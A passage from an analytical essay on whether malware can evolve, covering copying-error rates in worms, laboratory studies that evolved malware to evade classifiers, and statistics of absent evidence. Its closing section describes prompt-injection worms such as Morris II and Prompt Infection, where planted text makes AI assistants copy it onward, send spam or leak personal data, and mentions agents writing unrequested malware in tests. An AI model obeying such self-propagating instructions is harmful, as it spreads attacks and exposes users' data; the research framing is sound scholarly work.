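So in this comparison, the shortage of damaged copies matters more than brittle code. The shortage is partly due to Slammer's small number of infections. Assuming NPAD made 10 million copies, at least one in 25,000 was corrupt, which is 640 times the higher of the two network rates. The likely reason is Word's faulty copying routine, since nothing compared the new macro with the old one. A single bug in widely used software can cause much more variation than faulty hardware.

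WannaCry was about 10,000 times as large as Slammer, so there were many more chances for an error in each copy. Assuming 1,460 bytes per packet, each copy filled about 2,550 packets. At the higher network error rate, about one copy in 6,300 would arrive altered. Most of the altered copies would still work, because the code for spreading made up only a small part of the file.

This also provides a rough test of where the thousands of rare WannaCry files came from. Undetected network errors during the 5.1 million attempts that Sophos blocked in late 2018 would have produced at most about 820 altered files, far fewer than the 12,000 or so rare ones. Many of the rare files may have inherited their damage from copies that had been spreading since 2017. Otherwise, something else, such as the incomplete transfers that Brandt suspected, was altering files much more often than ordinary network errors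 do.

### Too many errors and too few

A high error rate has its own problem, because a replicator must leave at least one working copy on average. Suppose it makes R copies that would all spread if they were undamaged, with an average of m random errors per copy, and a share s of errors is harmless. Its lineage can maintain its numbers only if:

R × e^(−m(1 − s)) ≥ 1

With R = 10 (assumed) and s = 0.115, the limit is about 2.6 errors per copy. Above it, the lineage shrinks and eventually dies out. This limit is one form of the error threshold, which the chemist Manfred Eigen introduced in 1971. In Eigen's version, the threshold is the error rate above which the fittest sequence disappears among its own mutants, which can happen while the population survives.

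Slammer was at the other extreme, with about 40 million times fewer errors per copy than the limit of 2.6, even at the higher network rate. The share of copies that are both changed and still working is:

e^(−m(1 − s)) − e^(−m)

The first term is the share of copies with no harmful error, and the second subtracts those with no errors at all. With an average of one error per copy and s = 0.115, about 4.5% of copies are working variants, which is close to the maximum. With five errors per copy, the share falls to 0.5%, and a lineage with R = 10 dies out. At Slammer's higher error rate, only one copy in 139 million is a working variant.

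Flibi's author had apparently chosen a productive error rate, an estimated 1.2 flipped bits per copy. But in the example with one error per copy, 59% of the offspring fail, so a variant that copied itself exactly would quickly take over, as happened in Sperl's first long run. Error rates that supply plenty of variation are therefore hard to maintain unless something prevents or penalises exact copying.

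### Can speed and numbers make up for rare errors?

Iliopoulos and colleagues expected evolving malware to have shorter generations, stronger selection and higher mutation rates than living things. Malware designed to vary may mutate at a higher rate, but Slammer did not. *E. coli* acquires roughly one mutation per thousand cell divisions, thousands of times Slammer's estimated rate per copy.

Short generations also helped Slammer less than they might seem to, because the worm soon ran short of machines to infect. CAIDA (2003) estimated that each copy initially infected about seven machines a minute and that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that speed, going from one machine to 75,000, the point at which uninfected machines began to run out, takes only about 16 doublings, or a little over two minutes. Faster copying would have made them run out sooner without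 adding any generations.

Short generations would help a worm more if it could reinfect machines after their owners cleaned them. At the higher network rate, Slammer would need about 139 million successful infections to produce one viable variant. Assuming all 75,000 machines were cleaned and reinfected every hour, this would take 77 days. At the lower rate, it would take about 130 years.

But most viable variants would be neutral. Assuming one in 1,000 is an improvement, the wait at the higher rate would be about 210 years. A new ability that required several improvements would usually take longer.

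The reply is therefore weak for small worms that copy themselves exactly, and stronger for macro viruses and for very large, long-lived worms like WannaCry. These probably had enough copying errors to produce hundreds or thousands of working variants, so a low error rate alone cannot explain why none gained a major new ability.

### The chance of a replicator arising from random bytes

The estimates so far start with a working replicator. For one to arise from scratch, random bytes would have to form a program that can copy itself. Slammer is 376 bytes long and each byte has 256 possible values, so the chance of drawing exactly that worm at random is 1 in 256³⁷⁶, or about 10⁻⁹⁰⁵.

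This is the wrong figure for the chance of getting any replicator, because it counts only one sequence as a success. The right calculation divides the number of sequences that can replicate by the number of possible sequences, and it has to include other lengths.

Slammer did not need every byte to be exactly right. Moore and colleagues found that its author had put the wrong four-byte constant into its random-number generator, yet the worm spread rapidly. If we assume that any value of that constant would have worked, there were over four billion working versions, and the chance of random bytes producing one rises to about 10⁻⁸⁹⁶. If we assume instead that only 100 of the 376 bytes had to be exact, the chance is still only about 10⁻²⁴¹, so random bytes could not realistically produce a worm as complex as Slammer.

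Simpler replicators can be far more common. In *From Entropy to Information* (2015), a billion random Avida programs of 15 instructions included 58 self-replicators, all different, while none of a billion random letter sequences spelled "origins". The chance of drawing a replicator was about one in 17 million, roughly the same as guessing three bytes correctly. With 26 possible instructions, the chance of drawing one particular program of that length is about 6 × 10⁻²², which implies that almost 100 trillion different programs of that length can replicate.

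*Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) reports a search of all 209 billion Avida programs with eight instructions, which found 914 replicators. No program with seven instructions could replicate. A random program of 15 instructions was about 13 times as likely to be a replicator as a random program of eight, the shortest possible length.

Self-replicating programs have also appeared in systems other than Avida. John Koza found some in Lisp by random search, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025). *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) describes replicators that emerged when random programs in a variant of Brainfuck, a very simple language, interacted. In the experiment by Cicala and colleagues, the programs had to do all of the copying because the system never copied them.

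All of these systems routinely ran random code and made copying fairly easy, whereas ordinary computers rarely run random bytes. Suppose, very generously, that ten billion computers each ran 1,000 random sequences a second for fifty years. That would be about 1.6 × 10²² sequences, enough to produce a specific nine-byte sequence about three times, but probably not a specific ten-byte sequence.

McIlroy's eight-byte script is within this limit, but a computer would also have to save the random bytes under the right file name and run them as a script.

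A real accident would more likely start from software that already copies files or sends messages, as the ARPANET collapse did. The chance of an unplanned replicator arising this way depends on how many ordinary programs are only a few changes away from copying themselves, which nobody has measured.

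## Evolving malware in the laboratory

Some researchers have tried to evolve malware, mostly to test antivirus programs. They made the changes themselves instead of waiting for rare copying errors, and a bad run of changes could not wipe out their populations. Their experiments therefore test what selection can do without those two problems.

### Breeding new versions of Bagle

The versions of the email worm Bagle differed mainly in small details. The first version stopped working on 28 January 2004 and listened for commands on network port 6777, while the second stopped on 25 February and used port 8866. Noreen, Murtaza and colleagues (2009), in *Evolvable Malware*, used such differences as raw material:

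1. They took apart 15 versions and described each one as a list of 14 traits, such as the cut-off date, the port and the subject line of the email.
2. They collected the values that the Bagle family could use for each trait in a library.
3. A genetic algorithm started with 500 random combinations of these values. For 500 generations it selected the best, combined parts of two parents (crossover) and occasionally replaced a value with another (mutation).
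4. A code generator turned the resulting lists back into machine code.

The score of a combination was its average resemblance to a known version over all k traits:

F = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_k) / k

A combination that matched 7 of the 14 traits perfectly and the others not at all would score 0.5, and an exact copy would score 1. Noreen and colleagues used some versions for scoring and held back the rest. They argued that if the population produced a held-back version, it had effectively evolved a new virus, because that version had played no part in the selection.

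Average scores reached 0.79 to 0.96 against the versions used for scoring, but only 0.42 to 0.61 against the held-back ones. Selection was clearly working. If each trait had five possible values, 250,000 random draws would have only about a 1 in 24,000 chance of hitting a particular one of the roughly 6 billion combinations. But the scoring rewarded partial matches, which made the task a bit like opening a combination lock that reveals how many digits are right.

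The held-back versions are also a weaker test than they seem, because the library already contained their values and Bagle versions resemble one another. If two versions typically share half their traits, an exact copy of a version used for scoring would get about 0.5 against a held-back one, roughly what the evolved combinations got. Noreen and colleagues do not report how much the held-back versions overlapped with those used for scoring.

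They then scanned a sample of the evolved files. AVG recognised 98.98% of those from the scoring group. Symantec identified 26.64% of its sample as Bagle and 14.46% as another virus, Sality, and missed 58.9%. Noreen and colleagues took this as proof that they had evolved unseen malware, but they did not run the files, and a scanner could equally miss a worm that no longer worked. (Sality infects program files, so some of the original specimens may simply have been carrying it.)

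### Files that still had to work

Many later researchers evolved malware against classifiers, programs that learn from examples to tell malicious files from harmless ones. Dasgupta and Osman (2021), in *A Comparison of State-of-the-Art Techniques for Generating Adversarial Malware Binaries*, define the task as finding the fewest changes that make a classifier label a file harmless without changing what the file does. To preserve the file's behavior, some researchers changed only the parts that don't affect its function. Others ran each changed file in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, and discarded those that no longer worked as before.

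Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, used a sandbox. Their system, EvadeML, altered PDF documents that exploit a flaw in a PDF reader to download more malware. A PDF is a tree of objects such as pages, fonts and scripts. EvadeML deleted, inserted and replaced objects at random, taking the new ones from three harmless PDFs. It kept a population of 48 variants for up to 20 generations. Against a classifier called PDFrate, whose scores run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (malicious), the fitness of a variant was:

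- 0.5 minus the classifier's score, if the sandbox observed the original malicious behaviour;
- the lowest possible value, if it did not.

A positive value meant success. PDFrate's score for one file fell from 0.998 to 0.43 after EvadeML inserted some pages. The most important change was the increase in the number of fonts from 0 to 70. Most of the malicious PDFs that PDFrate had learned from contained no fonts, because their writers had not bothered to include any text.

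EvadeML found a working, undetected variant for all 500 files in the test, against both PDFrate and a second classifier, Hidost. This took less than six days for PDFrate and about two for Hidost. The 500 files came from a collection of 10,980, and most of the others were excluded because they showed no network activity in the sandbox. Hidost had missed 882 of the 1,384 files that passed the earlier checks even before EvadeML altered them. The 100% success rate therefore applies only to files that both classifiers initially detected.

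Some of these successes needed hardly any evolution. Inserting a single page object got 155 of the 500 files past PDFrate, and Xu and colleagues call their method "essentially a random search algorithm". Other files needed long series of changes, up to 354, so changes did accumulate, though many were probably useless. One series of 85 changes altered only 23 of the features Hidost examined. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) later used features that survived this kind of evasion to build classifiers that were harder to fool.

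AIMED applied a similar method to Windows programs. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), AIMED repeated selection, crossover and mutation until its variants evaded the detector, and tested whether they still worked. The survey notes that nobody ran such a test on the output of a similar system, MDEA, so some of the MDEA variants that evaded detection may not work.

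The sandbox was slow. AIMED needed almost four minutes for 100 queries to the detector, according to Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020), in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*. Their own system, GAMMA, made about 1,400 in the same time by doing without one. It only added pieces of harmless programs to a malicious file, in places where the computer would never execute them. Each candidate was a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each of 75 pieces to add. The genetic algorithm looked for the lowest value of:

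detector's score + λ × number of bytes added

A small λ gave large files that were hard to detect, and a large λ gave smaller files that were easier to detect.

Demetrio and colleagues tested GAMMA on 500 malicious programs, of which 18% were viruses and 8% were worms. The two target classifiers, GBDT and MalConv, normally caught 95% and 69% of malware. At best, GAMMA reduced these rates to 14% and 4% by adding about 1.2 and 0.9 megabytes to the average file.

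The researchers also uploaded 200 programs to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with about 70 antivirus products. On average, 46.6 products recognised an original file and 34.5 recognised the evolved version. But adding 50 kilobytes of random bytes alone lowered the average to 40.8, which means about one in eight of the products that had recognised a file no longer did. This makes it more plausible that accidental damage to unused parts of a file, as in WannaCry, sometimes helped malware in the wild.

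Success also depended heavily on the antivirus product. One recognised 93.5% of the 200 original programs but only 30.5% of the evolved versions, while another's rate fell only from 83.5% to 73%. GAMMA had no access to the detectors' inner workings. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), this lack of access typically makes such systems slower and can make them less successful.

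### Comparing evolution with ordinary disguises

Sen, Aydogan and Aysan (2018), in *Coevolution of Mobile Malware and Anti-Malware*, evolved Android malware and detectors together, so that each population had to adapt to the other. They started with nine families of real malware. Mutation applied one of six standard disguising techniques, such as renaming variables, inserting junk code or encrypting data. Crossover exchanged methods (named blocks of code) between apps, but only methods that took and returned the same types of data. Crossover still produced many apps that did not run, so the researchers used it rarely in their basic design and not at all in the coevolution runs.

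Six commercial antivirus products scanned the original malware and the best evolved app from each of nine families, making 54 scans of each set. They recognised the originals in 47 scans and the evolved apps in 31. Sen and colleagues also disguised the nine originals with Zelix KlassMaster, a commercial tool for making code hard to read. This worked slightly better than evolution, as the products recognised the disguised apps in only 29 scans. The evolved apps did better than this only after the researchers also renamed their files and packages, which was not part of the evolutionary search.

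In *Adapting Novelty towards Generating Antigens for Antivirus systems*, Murali and Velayutham (2022) evolved the assembly code of a virus, scoring variants on how unusual their code was rather than on whether they escaped detection. They measured this by how much each variant's instructions overlapped with those of the original and the rest of the population. For example, if two programs contain 12 distinct instructions in total and share 8 of them, the overlap is 8/12, or about 0.67. They report that the variants evaded over 98% of popular antivirus scanners. This fits the GAMMA result with random bytes, where being different also helped.

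### Changes in behaviour

None of the work on classifiers was meant to change what the malware did. Iliopoulos and colleagues had predicted that detection based on behaviour "would quickly become ineffective" if malware could evolve, but GAMMA provides no evidence for this. Demetrio and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not work against detectors that run the program, because the added content never affects the program's behaviour.

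Two studies from 2026 come closer. *Evaluating Endpoint Detection Robustness Against Genetic Algorithm Driven Code Transformations* (2026) scores variants of reverse shells, programs that give an attacker remote control of a computer, against detectors that examine behaviour as well as code. The variants must still do the same job. In *Survival of the Stealthiest*, Levenberg, Sviazhina and colleagues (2026) used a genetic algorithm to change how ransomware encrypts files, so that the computer's activity stays statistically close to normal. They report that the evolved patterns can evade monitors that watch behaviour. This change in behaviour could help malware survive, but it is not a new way to spread.

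Spreading did evolve in one study, though only in a mathematical model. Goranin and Čenys (2008), in *Genetic Algorithm Based Internet Worm Propagation Strategy Modeling*, described a worm's strategy with 30 settings, including how it chose addresses and which security flaws it used. The algorithm looked for strategies that would infect the most machines in a fixed, fairly short time. To estimate growth, it used a standard equation:

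da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, and K is the rate at which one infected machine infects others when nearly all are still clean. If K is 2 per hour and 10% of vulnerable machines are infected, the worm is infecting another 18% of all vulnerable machines per hour.

The algorithm could find new combinations of the options people had listed, but it could not add new methods to the list. Goranin and Čenys had no statistics on how many machines had each flaw, so they assigned the percentages at random. Which flaws the best strategies used would therefore depend partly on those random numbers.

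Bagle's 14 traits also included the file names the worm used on file-sharing networks. An evolved version could in principle have combined one version's file names with another's email text. But people had written the code for both ways of spreading, and nobody checked whether such a combination worked. None of the studies produced a program shown to spread in a new way.

### What people supplied

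| Study | Representation | Changes allowed | Measure of success | Check that it still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noreen and colleagues | 14 traits of Bagle | Exchanging or replacing known values | Resemblance to known versions | None, files not run |
| Xu and colleagues | Tree of PDF objects | Deleting, inserting or replacing objects | Classifier's score | Sandbox |
| Demetrio and colleagues | Amounts of harmless content to add | Changing the amounts | Detector's score and file size | Not needed, added content never runs |
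| Sen and colleagues | Graph of an Android app's methods | Six disguises, sometimes exchanging methods | Share of detectors fooled | Ten-minute test run after exchanges |
| Murali and Velayutham | Assembly code | Adding code without effect, exchanging blocks at safe points | Unusual code | Rules meant to keep the code valid |
| Goranin and Čenys | 30 settings of a modelled worm | Exchanging or replacing listed options | Modelled infections | None, no real worm |

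The researchers also supplied working malware to start from, and most of them limited the consequences of failure. In EvadeML, whenever a variant lost its malicious behaviour, the system replaced it with the original file or with one of the best variants so far. The population therefore stayed at 48 however many variants broke, whereas a worm in the wild has to make up its own losses. A failed variant had no consequences beyond the sandbox time it used, unlike the crashes that Nachenberg expected to give a virus away. The sandbox could test about 1,000 files an hour.

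Zellome and Ludwig's engine had carried some of this machinery inside the virus. In the laboratory studies all of it was outside the malware.

### Whether malware can evolve, and whether it needs help

Malware can evolve in the sense that random changes and selection can turn known malware into a working program that detectors miss. EvadeML is the best evidence, because the sandbox confirmed that the variants still worked. But a separate program did all the copying, changing and selecting. EvadeML's PDFs cannot copy themselves, and the worms in GAMMA's sample never had to. Sperl's programs on Windows XP were closer to malware that evolves by itself, since they made and altered their own copies, though they gained no clear new ability.

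The other conclusion is that malware evolves only when designers remove the obstacles. The broken apps from Sen's crossover and the corrupted variants in EvadeML show that the obstacles are real. But to show that malware can't evolve without designers' help, researchers would have to take away one kind of help at a time, and most of them provided every kind at once.

As a partial test, Demetrio and colleagues ran GAMMA with only a yes-or-no verdict from the detector instead of a score. In one comparison, GBDT then caught 21% of the files instead of 22%, and MalConv caught 4% instead of 10%, so information about partial progress was not essential. Murali and Velayutham managed without any verdict during the search. However, when Demetrio and colleagues added random bytes instead of pieces of harmless programs, the two classifiers caught nearly as many files as they had before anything was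 added. The material that people supplied therefore mattered more against these classifiers than detailed feedback did.

The accidental variants of CIH and the macro viruses are also evidence against the word "only", because they kept spreading without such help. The weaker claim that design made useful changes common enough to find within days is more plausible.

These experiments show much less about new abilities. Most of the researchers required a variant to do exactly what the original did, so they would have discarded or never generated a program that did something new. The absence of new ways to spread is therefore mostly a result of that requirement and is very weak evidence that malware cannot evolve them. A fairer test would let self-copying programs compete on how many descendants they leave and pick up working functions from the software around them, as Iliopoulos and colleagues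 proposed. None of these studies tried this.

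## What decades without wild-evolved malware can and cannot show

Researchers did not design the laboratory studies to produce new abilities, so the main evidence that malware does not gain them by accident is that nobody has reported a case in the wild. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely someone would have been to notice a case.

### When finding nothing is evidence

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that a saying sometimes used by statisticians, "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", cannot be literally true. *Objective Evidence and Absence* (Strevens 2008) explains his argument with fossils. An expedition is more likely to find a fossil of a form between two species if they share an ancestor than if they don't, so it is less likely to find none if they share one. Finding none is therefore some evidence against a shared ancestor, though perhaps very little.

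How much it counts depends on a ratio:

P(nothing found | hypothesis true) ÷ P(nothing found | hypothesis false)

If no worm ever evolved a new ability, the probability of finding none is 1. If one did and analysts had a 99% chance of finding it, the probability of finding none is 0.01, so finding none should divide the odds that one existed by 100. If they had only a 1% chance of finding it, that probability is 0.99 and the odds barely change.

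The design, medium and partial-evolution readings all lead us to expect no major evolved worm, so the absence of one gives almost no reason to prefer any of these readings to the others. The absence does count against the view that networks full of copying programs will readily produce new abilities, which Chris Langton's 1995 prediction seems to assume.

### A bound on the rate

Let r be the average number of times per successful copy that malware gains a new ability through undirected change. Let E, the exposure, be the number of successful copies, and let c be the chance that somebody recognises such a case and records it. The expected number of recorded cases is r × E × c. If the cases are independent, then:

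chance of no recorded case = e^(−r × E × c)

Ecologists use the same formula to decide when to stop looking for an invasive species. In September 2014 a trap caught a young brown treesnake on Rota, a Pacific island that had no snakes. The species had already wiped out most of the native forest birds on Guam. Searchers covered 639 kilometres of Rota without finding a population, which was strong evidence against a dense population but weak evidence against a sparse one. In *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response*, Yackel Adams, Lardner and colleagues (2018) calculated that if there had been one snake per four hectares, the searchers should have found 4.59 on average, so the chance of finding none was e^(−4.59), or 1%. With one snake per square kilometre, they should have found 0.18, and the chance of finding none was 83%.

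For malware, we can ask for the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with an empty record. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the chance of an empty record falls to 5% when r × E × c is about 3. This gives a 95% upper bound:

r = 3 ÷ (E × c)

The table compares a high chance of recognition with a low one, given ten billion successful copies. All inputs are made up for illustration.

| | High recognition | Low recognition |
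|---|---|---|
| Chance of recognition, c | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Upper bound on r | 6 per 10 billion copies | 3 per 10 million copies |
| Expected cases at that rate | 6 | 3,000 |
| Chance of an empty record if the true expected number is 10 | 0.7% | 99% |

The expected number of cases at the upper bound is 3 ÷ c, however many copies malware has made. An empty record is therefore compatible with a few cases if recognition was good and with thousands if it was poor.

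The upper bound is a limit on the true rate, not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new contrast agent for medical scans that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The upper bound on the risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, although the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. Combining the new results with an expectation based on the old agent gave an average estimate of 0.022%, about 80 times lower than the bound.

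Using the upper bound is not always cautious, either. Winkler and colleagues also describe a newborn who was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 negative results. Using the upper bound as the false positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, whereas their average estimate gave 5.3%. Similarly, an investigator who took 3,000 as the likely number of accidental cases would be too quick to blame an accident for an unfamiliar worm with no known author.

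### Would anyone have recognised a case?

A case enters the record only if someone collects a specimen, selects it for close study, notices the new ability, works out that nobody designed it and publishes the finding. If each of these five steps has an 87% chance of success, c, the chance that all five succeed, is about 0.5. If each has a 25% chance, c is about 0.001, and it could be that low without anyone being especially careless.

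Collecting specimens is probably the easiest step. *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti, 2018) examined the 1,261,882 new files that one large security company received through its sharing feeds on 18 November 2015. Of these, 172,612 were ordinary Windows programs. The paper also cites an earlier study that found most specimens from targeted attacks had been in a collection for months or years before anyone discovered the attacks, but no analyst had looked at them closely.

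Most files never reach an analyst. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues built an automatic system that filtered out about 85% of the Windows programs and left 26,192 as a high priority for people to examine. The system grouped programs that behaved alike when it ran them. If at least 90% of a group had the same family name, the system gave that name to the rest, and it labeled 1,085 files this way. An accidental variant that behaved like its parent would be hard to find with this method. A variant with a new way to spread might behave differently enough to stand out if it used the new ability during a test run of about five minutes.

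The system also discarded 9,869 corrupted files. Most could not run, so discarding them probably lost few variants that could have evolved further. It did lose evidence of how often copying goes wrong.

According to Crandall and colleagues, experts analysed a specimen thoroughly only if they could reproduce its behaviour on a newly installed system. Otherwise, they looked for a similar specimen that was more predictable. This avoids wasted effort, but an accidental variant is more likely than most specimens to behave unpredictably. Analysts who work with clean specimens also rarely see how two kinds of malware interact, and such interactions produced the worms that carried viruses and the macro viruses that picked up foreign macros.

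Analysts also tend to assume that malware has an author. Spafford attributed the small number of new worms after 1988 to the difficulty of writing them. He was probably right, but this would not explain why no worm had arisen without a writer. Cabir, the first worm seen spreading among mobile phones, had variants named Cabir.A to Cabir.Z, but readers cannot tell from the letters whether a person made each one.

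One reason to think recognition was sometimes much better than this is that a successful variant would leave many specimens. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of recognition, a thousand specimens would give a 63% chance that somebody recognised at least one. But the chances are probably not independent, because a scanner that gives the first specimen its parent's name is likely to give the other 999 the same name.

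The other reason is that researchers examined viruses much more closely when there were fewer of them. In the 1990s they told some macro viruses apart by a single bit. *What a waste* describes how antivirus laboratories later turned from classification and deep analysis to managing huge numbers of "largely uninteresting variants". In a made-up example, malware makes 100 million copies in the early period, with a 30% chance of recognition, and ten billion later, with a 0.1% chance. Multiplying copies by recognition gives 30 million for the early period and 10 million for the later one, so the early period would contribute three quarters of the evidence with about 1% of the copies.

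Strevens argues that disagreement about such probabilities makes absence poor scientific evidence. If the expedition finds the fossil, everyone must accept that the intermediate form existed, however unlikely they thought the find was. If it finds nothing, people will disagree about how much the failure counts, and he thinks agreeing only that it counts a little is worthless. Likewise, one well-documented evolved worm would settle whether malware can gain abilities by accident, but no number of years without one could. His conclusion seems too strong here, though, because people who disagree about c can still agree on a range. Anyone who accepts that c is at least 0.001 should also accept the bound of 3,000 cases, which is loose but still informative.

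Researchers could narrow the range by measuring how often analysts recognize accidental variants. Yackel Adams and colleagues could estimate how often searchers miss a snake because other researchers had searched an enclosure on Guam that held a known population of 117. Similarly, researchers could add known accidental variants to a company's incoming files and count how many its analysts identify as accidental. Nobody seems to have done this. Even a rough measurement would help, because the amount of searching required depends heavily on the chance of detection. In *Optimising monitoring efforts for secretive snakes*, when the chance of detection per visit falls from 33% to 19%, the number of visits needed for 95% confidence rises from 7 to 15.

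### Do unnoticed forms spread better?

Selection might have made evolved malware harder to find. Iliopoulos and colleagues expected selection to favour malware that resembles harmless programs, because antivirus companies try hard to avoid false alarms.

There is some indirect evidence that conspicuous malware does worse. Crandall and colleagues studied two years of attacks from 1,453 networks on a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts attackers. One kind of attack was typical of the worm Blaster. Another was typical of the worm Sasser and of botnets, which are groups of machines that an attacker controls remotely. The two kinds came from the same network less often than they would have if neither affected the other. Blaster made machines restart, often several times a day. Crandall and colleagues suggest that this drove some administrators to block both kinds of attack, so that the worms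 were in effect competing for people's patience. They also suggest that attackers who ran botnets repaired the flaw that Blaster used, to keep the machines stable and their own programs unnoticed. If the second explanation is right, people deliberately created much of the advantage of being inconspicuous.

Selection favours whichever variant leaves the most copies, and this need not be the quiet one. Suppose a quiet worm survives on each machine for three years and infects one new machine a month, leaving 36 copies. A loud worm that infects 100 machines on its first day and is gone the next leaves nearly three times as many. Being quiet helps only if the extra time on each machine makes up for slower spreading.

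The possibility of hidden cases is a good reason to use a low value of c. But the empty record is not evidence that hidden cases exist, because we would see the same record if there had been none.

### Does the bound apply to other replicators?

The snake researchers expected snakes on Rota to be better fed than those on Guam and therefore less active, so they halved the chance of detection from 7% to 3.5%. They also gave results for values as low as 1%. A rate from one group of cases applies to a new case only if the two are similar enough, and it is often unclear which group to use. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

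For malware, it helps to split the rate into three parts:

r = u × s × b

The factors u, the chance of an undetected change, and s, the share of changed copies that still spread, come from the earlier estimate of viable variants. The new factor, b, is the share of those spreading copies that gain a new ability. The absence of wild-evolved malware limits only the product of the three, so if u and s are small enough, it places no useful limit on b.

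The Slammer outbreak, an extreme example, provides almost no evidence about whether changed worms can improve. By the earlier high estimate, network errors would have produced an average of only 0.0005 working variants during the whole outbreak. Even if every working variant had gained a new ability, an improved worm would have been very unlikely to appear.

The macro virus NPAD provides a better test of b, since it had about 200 accidental variants. If researchers would have noticed any major new ability among them, the 95% upper bound on b is 3/200, or 1.5%. This limit is loose, since living things evolve even though, as Iliopoulos and colleagues note, beneficial mutations are usually a very small fraction of all their mutations. Mackenzie's 2,725 WannaCry files would give a tighter limit of 0.11%, but many of the files probably differed mainly in the useless archive.

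Suppose a new kind of replicator makes copying errors 1,000 times as often as the malware in the high-recognition example, and its changed copies are five times as likely to work. If b is the same, the upper bound on r rises 5,000-fold. In ten billion copies, the expected number of cases at the bound rises from 6 to 30,000. Even thousands of cases would therefore be consistent with decades of experience with the old malware. That experience doesn't show that thousands are likely, though, because the true rate for the old malware could be far below its bound, and b could be lower in the new kind.

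Combining very different kinds of malware causes the same problem. If macro viruses made 100 million of the ten billion copies and recognition was 50% for both kinds, the bound for macro viruses alone is 100 times looser than the combined one. Adding billions of exact copies of machine-code worms makes the evidence look stronger, but we learn little about macro viruses from them.

### Had people already taken the opportunities?

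Human malware writers could also explain the absence, since they can find and exploit a software flaw much faster than random changes can. Once a worm has used the flaw, people patch it or other malware takes over the machines. Crandall and colleagues list several such takeovers. Welchia attacked Blaster, for example, and Gaobot.AJS disabled Sasser after entering machines through the same flaw. An accidental variant that could exploit the same flaw a year later would have few machines left to infect. Antivirus tools would also remove whole families before their rare variants could spread.

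Competition is a reasonable explanation for the lack of a major outbreak, but it explains the lack of smaller gains less well. It may stop a new ability from spreading widely, but it does not prevent the change that creates the ability. Human authors also released thousands of working replicators, which meant there was far more code that could change by accident.

If human competition were the main obstacle, malware whose authors had moved on should have had a better chance to evolve. The worm Allaple and the virus Virut are possible test cases. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues describe both as over ten years old, yet the two families made up about 41% of the Windows programs in their one-day sample, with Allaple alone accounting for 54,097 files. But Allaple is polymorphic, so its copies differ by design. The researchers also set these files aside as a known family before grouping the others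 by behaviour, so they would not have found an accidental new ability among them. Without closer study, the continued spread of old malware is not much evidence for or against the objection.

### Origins, changes and new abilities

Years are a more natural measure of exposure than copies when estimating how often new replicators arise. Suppose an unplanned replicator that disrupted the whole internet would have had an even chance of being recognised as unplanned. Forty years without such a report would then give an upper bound of 3/(40 × 0.5), or 0.15 a year, which is about one every seven years. If recognition were certain, the bound would be about one every 13 years. We can conclude that such events are not routine, but not that they are impossible. If the ARPANET messages of 1980 count as an unplanned replicator, one such event has already happened, on a much smaller network.

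The absence of wild-evolved malware is even weaker evidence about small, local cases. If a faulty program began to copy itself inside one company, the engineers would probably stop it and fix the bug. Any record would be in their bug reports, not in a malware collection. A search for unplanned replicators should therefore start with accounts of software failures.

Researchers documented accidental changes to designed replicators in the corrupted CIH and hundreds of macro virus variants, so there is no absence of such changes to explain. The documented cases give a minimum count, but they don't show how often such changes occurred. Similarly, official guidance on medicines advises against using the rate of spontaneous reports to decide how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

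The absence of known wild-evolved malware is most informative about major outbreaks. Accidental changes probably very rarely or never built up into new abilities that caused one. Many analysts took the largest worms apart, and an unfamiliar way to spread would have attracted their attention even if they first assumed that someone had written it. They could easily have missed smaller gains in obscure or long-lived malware. Researchers could still look for these gains because security companies keep old files, and a large collection of Allaple specimens from different years would be a sensible place to start.

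## Self-replicating language-model agents so far

Since 2024, several research groups have built replicators out of language models. In nearly all cases a person wrote the instruction to copy, so these replicators were designed, like the Morris worm. The exceptions are a few tests where agents wrote malware their task did not call for, but it is less clear that anything copied itself.

### What an agent can copy

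The smallest thing that can spread between agents is a prompt, the text containing a model's instructions. A prompt replicates if it causes one agent to send it to another agent that also follows it. It can be a few sentences long because the agents and their mail systems do the copying, much as McIlroy's eight-byte script relied on an existing copy program.

An agent can also copy its software, the ordinary program that sends prompts to a model and carries out the actions the model chooses. This program can be small if the model runs on somebody else's server, but the server's owner can cut it off. If the agent also copies the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, the copy needs no outside server, but the agent has to move much more data. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes putting a very small model, with 1 billion weights,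 on a cheap home-automation computer. The model's file was 768 megabytes, about 200 times the size of WannaCry and 2 million times the size of Slammer.

A model that small may also be too unreliable to run a worm, which has to get many steps right in a row. Saxton gave one such model a list of three devices and told it to refuse requests for any others. When Saxton asked for a garage light that was not on the list, the model produced a command to switch it on. The test covered only one model and six prompts.

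Installing a working model on a second machine is copying, but it doesn't show replication unless the new copy can do the same. Only some of the experiments tested this.

### Prompts that spread between agents

In March 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi presented Morris II, a worm named after the 1988 Morris worm. It targeted assistants that read and answer email. The researchers wrote a message containing text that made the model copy that text into its reply. The reply carried the text to another user's assistant, which could pass it on. In the researchers' test systems, the text also made assistants send spam or leak personal data.

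In October 2024, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari described Prompt Infection, which worked in a similar way among agents that cooperate on a task. One agent read a document with planted instructions and passed them to the next agent along with its work. In both studies, people wrote the text, including the instruction to copy it, and wanted it to spread unchanged. A model might still paraphrase the text, so exact copying is less certain than it was for Slammer.

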